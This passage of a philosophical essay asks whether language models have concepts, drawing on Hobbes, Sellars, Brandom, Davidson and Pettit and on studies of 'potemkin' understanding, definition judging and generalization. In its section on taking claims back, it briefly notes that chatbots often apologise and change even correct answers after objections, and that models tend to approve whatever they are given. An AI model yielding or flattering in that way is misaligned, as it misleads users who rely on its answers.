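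But it isn't conclusive, because a chain of learned connections, from webs to spiders and from spiders to eight, would give the same answer and respond to the exchange in the same way. We would have more reason to reject that explanation if we knew that the model represents legs as something that spiders have, but we can't tell that from the word lists.

Even if the model does think about spiders, that doesn't show that a creature could do so without public signs. The model was trained largely on text that people wrote to one another, and the patterns it used in reasoning were patterns for words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this may be because a language model can produce only words. That would explain the form its reasoning takes, but we still wouldn't know whether a system that had never learned from words could reason about kinds at all.

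## A language model that can define a word and misapply it

Researchers can also test a language model from the outside, by asking it to define a word and then to use it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyming scheme is. It answered correctly that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then asked it to supply the last word of the third line in a four-line ABAB poem whose other lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost". GPT-4o chose "soft", although "about" would have rhymed and made sense. When the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered that it doesn't.

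They call such a failure a *potemkin*, after the Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

The main experiment covered seven models and 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choices) and 11 psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then looked at how often a model that had given a correct definition failed to use the concept:

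| Task | Example | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say whether two words form a slant rhyme (a near rhyme) | about 28% |
| Produce | Invent a game in which one player has a strategy that is always best | 40% |
| Edit | Fill a gap in a poem so that it is a haiku | 40% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent wrong answers on the first task. (The paper reports 0.55 for it, because the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1.)

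Some of these failures may have little to do with the concepts. One task in game theory was to write a three-by-three table of payoffs, all different, with a specified number of outcomes in which neither player could do better without the other doing worse. A student who understood that idea could easily get the table wrong. For the biases, models read Reddit posts and judged whether the writer showed, for example, naive cynicism. The majority view of three psychologists counted as the right answer. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified about 41 per cent of these posts but only 9 per cent of the examples from game theory, where the answers are clear-cut.

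The poem is harder to explain away. GPT-4o could correctly classify "out" and "soft" as not rhyming, so its error is unlike that of a person deaf from birth, who might define the scheme perfectly and still choose the wrong word because rhyme is a matter of sound.

### Whether people show the same gap

Mancoridis and colleagues have an explanation of why short exams work for people. Let *f* be someone's interpretation of a concept, which counts each possible example or definition as right or wrong, and let *c* be the correct interpretation. A set of questions *S* is a *keystone* if

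every human *f* that agrees with *c* on all of *S* agrees with *c* everywhere.

Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will define the form wrongly and make the same mistake when writing one, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. A model may misunderstand a concept in a way that no person does, and it could then pass *S* and fail elsewhere.

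The experiment takes a correct definition as its keystone. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this is plainly wrong about people, because students memorise definitions that they can't apply. The post also criticises the researchers for not giving people the same questions, though its author doubts that people would fail as often as the models did.

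The objection seems right about definitions. Hart and colleagues asked adults about a triangle's third angle, and many of those who did no better than chance had probably learned the relevant theorem at school. Mancoridis and colleagues tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as a definition. The models' later answers were only modestly more reliable under it, so memorised definitions don't fully explain their errors. But without human scores, we can't tell how unusual those errors are.

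The pigeons sorted well without any word for what they were sorting, whereas a model can define a word and still sort badly. Being able to define something is evidently not just a later stage of being able to sort it.

A model that sorts instances badly may still be able to think about the property. A person who has read that an anacoluthon is a sudden break in the grammar of a sentence can wonder whether Homer used many of them, and still miss one on the page. So the failures are direct evidence that the model lacks the concept in the weak sense, but only indirect evidence that it lacks the concept in the strong sense. If a model's use of a word had very little to do with how it treated the instances, we would have less reason to think the word was about the property.

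### Newer models

All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. A second experiment by Mancoridis and colleagues included two more models, and gives some idea of what changed as *reasoning models*, which write out their working before they answer, became common. Each model produced examples and non-examples of the 32 concepts, then classified them in a separate query. GPT-4o's classifications contradicted its original answers in about 32 per cent of cases, compared with under 2 per cent for the reasoning model o3-mini.

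But reasoning didn't help in a third experiment, in which the models wrote new questions, answered them and graded the answers. The researchers counted about 33 per cent of o3-mini's grades as wrong, compared with 23 per cent of GPT-4o's.

In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, 4,618 definitions from an international standard and a falsified version of each, made by deleting a phrase or replacing a few words. Most of the models caught the false definitions with high accuracy but also rejected many true ones, although the researchers had expected them to accept the true definitions and miss the false ones. Opus 4.6 was the exception, often noticing a problem but accepting the definition anyway. A model that tends to find fault will also mark down its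 own correct answers, which could account for part of o3-mini's score.

Some of the rejections may not be mistakes. The standard defines a hyperparameter as a variable that sets the structure of a neural network and how it is trained. Other kinds of machine learning have hyperparameters too, so an expert might well call that definition incorrect. Ejaz and colleagues also tested only how models judge definitions, so their study doesn't show whether newer models still misapply words they can define. It does show that we can't assume definitions are the easy part for models of 2026.

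### Names without triangles

A language model learns from public signs that people already use. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) gives the example of learning to predict "mat" after "the cat sat on the". A model trained only on text is in the opposite position to Hobbes's deaf man, who had triangles in front of him but no names for them. It has the names, and a vast number of sentences that people have made with them, but has never been shown a triangle.

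A language model can state that the angles of every triangle add up to two right angles, and give the proof, but people had already written both down. Better evidence would come from a rule that nobody has written about. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes tests with invented languages. One rule was to mark the irrelevant verb in a text with a rare pair of letters. All the models showed some evidence of following every rule except the hardest. The result is modest, but a model can't get it by repeating familiar sentences.

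For Hobbes, a general sentence saves the speaker from starting again with each new case. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) comes close to testing this. Models solved school mathematics problems, wrote a general formula for each and then applied their own formula to new numbers. Two models were 1.4 percentage points apart when solving the problems directly, but 15 points apart when applying their formulas to new numbers. In another test, the models had to apply a fixed rule repeatedly. As the input grew from 5 digits to 35, the accuracy of the open model Qwen3-32B fell from 90 to 39 per cent.

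People also make more slips in longer calculations, and a wrong answer from Kripke's tired adder doesn't change what he means by "plus". We call his answer a slip partly because he would correct it if he had time to check. We would need to know whether a model would do the same, and these are not the strongest models of 2026. Still, writing down the right formula doesn't spare a model the new labour if it then doesn't follow the formula.

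Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, is more sceptical, arguing that what looks like reasoning reflects statistical regularities the model picked up from text, and that nothing guarantees its conclusions are consistent. That may be true, but Hobbes doesn't claim that having names for things guarantees consistency in people either. He thinks people regularly mislead themselves when their words shift in meaning.

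Hobbes would have a different reason for doubt. On his account, a speaker has images as well as names, and hearing "triangle" brings some particular triangle to mind. In a model trained only on text, a name can only call up other names. This doubt is weaker for models that also process pictures. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to photographs of the bridge as well as to its name.

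### Following a claim and taking it back

Text is a good source for what Brandom requires, because people often write down what follows from a claim and what it rules out. A model trained on text could easily fill in his table for "red", "green" and "coloured".

Using the connections consistently is harder. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) reports that language models show "profound conceptual inconsistency" across a hierarchy of concepts, in which some concepts fall under others as scarlet falls under red. The models became more consistent when a separate procedure reasoned over the hierarchy and forced their answers to agree with it. Someone who said that a tie was scarlet but denied that it was coloured would be making the kind of mistake that Brandom has in mind. Mancoridis and colleagues found similar self-disagreements, in which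 a model offered something as a slant rhyme and then denied that it was one. But they asked the second question in a separate query, so the model had no record of its first answer, and the disagreement was closer to a speaker forgetting what she said than to her contradicting herself.

People are inconsistent too. Brandom cares whether a speaker gives up one of two incompatible claims when someone points out the conflict. Chatbots often apologise and change their answer after an objection, but that shows little if they would do the same when the first answer was right. Mancoridis and colleagues had to guard against models' tendency to approve of whatever they are given. A fair test would raise equally confident objections to a model's right and wrong answers. If the model withdrew many more of the wrong ones, it would be treating the objections as reasons to think again rather than as instructions.

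Sellars would also want a model to recognise when appearances are reliable. John in the tie shop learns that a blue tie can look green. A model that accepts images could show that it has learned something similar by declining to name the colour of a tie photographed under yellow light and asking for another photograph.

### Being wrong about something that others can see

Davidson and Pettit both require a creature to be able to regard itself as mistaken about a world it shares with others. Language models get corrections from three sources.

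During training, developers have people rate a model's answers and adjust the weights towards the answers people prefer. This trains the model to meet a human standard, but in much the same way that grain trained the pigeons to meet the experimenter's. The model can change its response without having considered the old one a mistake. Schüle thinks this stage mostly controls a model's output and leaves its grasp of meaning about the same, since models without it already had similar abilities. He cites Mollo and Millière for the opposite view.

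In conversation, the correction comes while the model can still act on it. A user and a model can disagree about a poem, as Pettit's hunters disagree about the animal at dusk, because both have the poem in front of them. They can't disagree in this way about a tie that the user sees and the model knows only from the user's description. GPT-4o gave two responses to the same word, first using "soft" as a rhyme for "out" and then denying that they rhyme. It had everything it needed to conclude that the first response was a mistake, but it didn't check until someone asked.

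Models can also correct one another. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), three models took turns defining 20 concepts and finding counterexamples to the definitions. One such definition is that lying is saying something you don't believe, but an actor on stage does that without lying. This exchange is similar to what Pettit's humanoids do when they compare responses. However, models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes, as a whole generation of people can.

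The third source is the world. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use this feedback to change how they act. Such a system consists of a language model and a *harness*, a program that lets the model do things like search the web or run code. Suppose a model writes a haiku, runs a program that counts eight syllables in the second line, and rewrites the line. A thermostat also adjusts when a reading is off, so this alone isn't doubt. But if the model then also counted the syllables in two earlier poems it had accepted as haiku, it would be treating its own sorting as unreliable.

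The harness may be doing the checking, by rejecting bad poems and calling the model again until one passes. A functionalist such as Pettit could still credit the whole system with the checking, as we credit a person with remembering an appointment they wrote in a diary. But the system would have to check its *judgement* that something is a haiku. If it only tries again until the counter gives the right number, it is pursuing a goal, as the pigeon does.

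For Davidson, tools matter because they give the model and the user something they can both respond to. If both can open the same file, one of them can be wrong about what is in it.

### Whether the model's words mean anything

A model that writes "I was mistaken" may not be admitting anything, because its sentences may not mean anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that they don't:

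1. Words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions.
2. Language models can't have these intentions.
3. So what they produce is meaningless.

To support the first step, they imagine that Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a cricket bat, and everybody else assumes that is what she meant. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so what she meant must have depended on her intention. She doesn't need to have put that intention into words; it is enough that her thought about a flying mammal explains why she said it.

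For the second step, they argue that a model converts "bat" into the same list of numbers whichever sort of bat the text is about, and that it learns only which tokens tend to occur together. They add that nothing in the model even indicates that its numbers stand for language rather than, for example, proteins.

The point about "bat" holds only for the input. Schüle explains that a model's later representation of a word depends on the context, so "play" is represented differently in "the children play" and "theatrical play". When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", the model gave a different number of legs. An internal state connected with a kind of animal therefore explained its answer. That is quite close to how Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe an unspoken intention. Their best reply is that any set of numbers has many possible interpretations,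 and that nothing inside the model makes this pattern stand for spiders.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in a 2024 paper that Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss at length, think that the interpretation comes from outside the model. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and knows nothing else about him. It was Gödel who proved it. When Lucy repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, because she picked up the name from people who use it for him. A language model also picks up its words from people. Even if it has access only to text, that text has a history of meaningful use.

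Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, following Kripke, that a person who borrows a name must intend to use it as others do. Someone who likes the sound of "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that this intention must be very slight, since few speakers could state it, and that they see no clear argument that models can't have it. A model keeps using "Peano" for the mathematician unless told otherwise, and most of us may do no more than that.

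Brandom's parrot is a problem for this view, because it also picked up "red" from people who use the word for red things. If that is enough, the parrot refers to red too, and reference doesn't require understanding. Mandelkern and Linzen could require more interaction with other speakers than a parrot has, or they could accept this result. Lucy's case shows that a word can refer to a thing even when the person using it knows nothing true about that thing. So even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right that a model's word "triangularity" refers to triangularity, we would still have to find out whether the model thinks about triangularity.

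Steven Piantadosi, one of the researchers who studied counting among the Tsimane', and Felix Hill look for meaning inside the model instead. In a 2022 paper, they appeal to the view that a word's meaning depends on the role its concept plays in someone's reasoning and actions. The simplest example is "and". We can infer "it is cold and wet" from "it is cold" and "it is wet", and we can infer either of those from the combined sentence.

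Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant that models use "and" in this way. But they point out that an electrical circuit whose lamp lights only when both switches are on has the same structure, and nobody thinks the circuit means "and". The structure amounts to "and" only if the things it joins are meaningful. Piantadosi and Hill could reply that the circuit has only two switches, whereas a model relates "and" to thousands of other words, each with its own place in the pattern. A richer pattern fits fewer interpretations, but it may never fit only one, so this reply works better for logical words than for "bat" or "red", which also have to connect with things in the world. *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026) observes that most tests of how models combine meanings only require translating one set of symbols into another. As its title indicates,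 models can also work out which thing a phrase refers to, but less readily.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a language, English\*, that has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If English\* texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights and produce the same sentences. They conclude that the model's output doesn't depend on what the words mean.

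If "cold" meant *hot*, though, people would write that fire is cold, so the statistics would normally change. To keep the texts identical, we would have to alter the world to match, or reinterpret all the words together so that every true sentence stayed true. Even then, Mandelkern and Linzen could say that the two models' identical sentences mean different things because they come from different communities. The argument is therefore stronger against the view that all of meaning is inside the model than against the view that some of it depends on the model's history.

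Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that we can learn from a chatbot. Readers give its sentences an "ersatz" meaning by treating them as though a competent speaker had written them, much as we might read a sentence in the trail of an ant. This explains why the sentences are useful. But they also hold that when a model is asked whether any mammals can fly and answers that bats can, nothing determines which sort of bat the answer is about. This is harder to accept, because if we asked what these bats eat, the model would go on to write about insects, which the ant could not do.

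### What each verdict depends on

The table shows whether a language model would likely have concepts in the strong sense under each theory. None of these philosophers would decide this by whether the model can define a word. Hobbes, Sellars and Davidson never saw such a system, so their entries are extrapolations.

| Theory | The fact that decides it | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | Whether general sentences control what the model does in new cases, and whether its names call up anything besides names | Refuses if the model has only text; could grant if it also has pictures and follows its own rules |
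| Sellars and Brandom | Whether the model gives up claims for good reasons and keeps the rest | Refuse unless it does so reliably |
| Davidson | Whether the model and other speakers respond to the same things, and whether it can recognise a belief of its own as false | Refuses for most conversation; could grant for a model with tools |
| Pettit | Whether the system tries to sort correctly and takes disagreement as a sign of error | Could grant for a model with tools |
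| Piantadosi and Hill | Whether the model's internal states are related as our concepts are | Could grant, most easily for logical words |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Whether anything in the model amounts to an intention to communicate | Refuse |

Mandelkern and Linzen are not in the table because their theory is about what words refer to, and a speaker can refer to something without understanding it.

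The hardest thing to show about an animal was that it had a property in mind when no instance was present. A model routinely writes sentences about properties, such as "Red is closer to orange than to blue." If it means these sentences and holds to them for reasons, little else is needed for it to have concepts in the strong sense. Otherwise, its sentences are no better evidence of concepts than the parrot's.

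The verdicts also depend on different things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's depends on the model's internal states, so giving it a camera or a syllable counter would change their verdict only if it led to new internal states. Davidson's and Pettit's depend partly on what the model can check and with whom, so a developer could change their verdicts by connecting the model to tools, without changing its weights.
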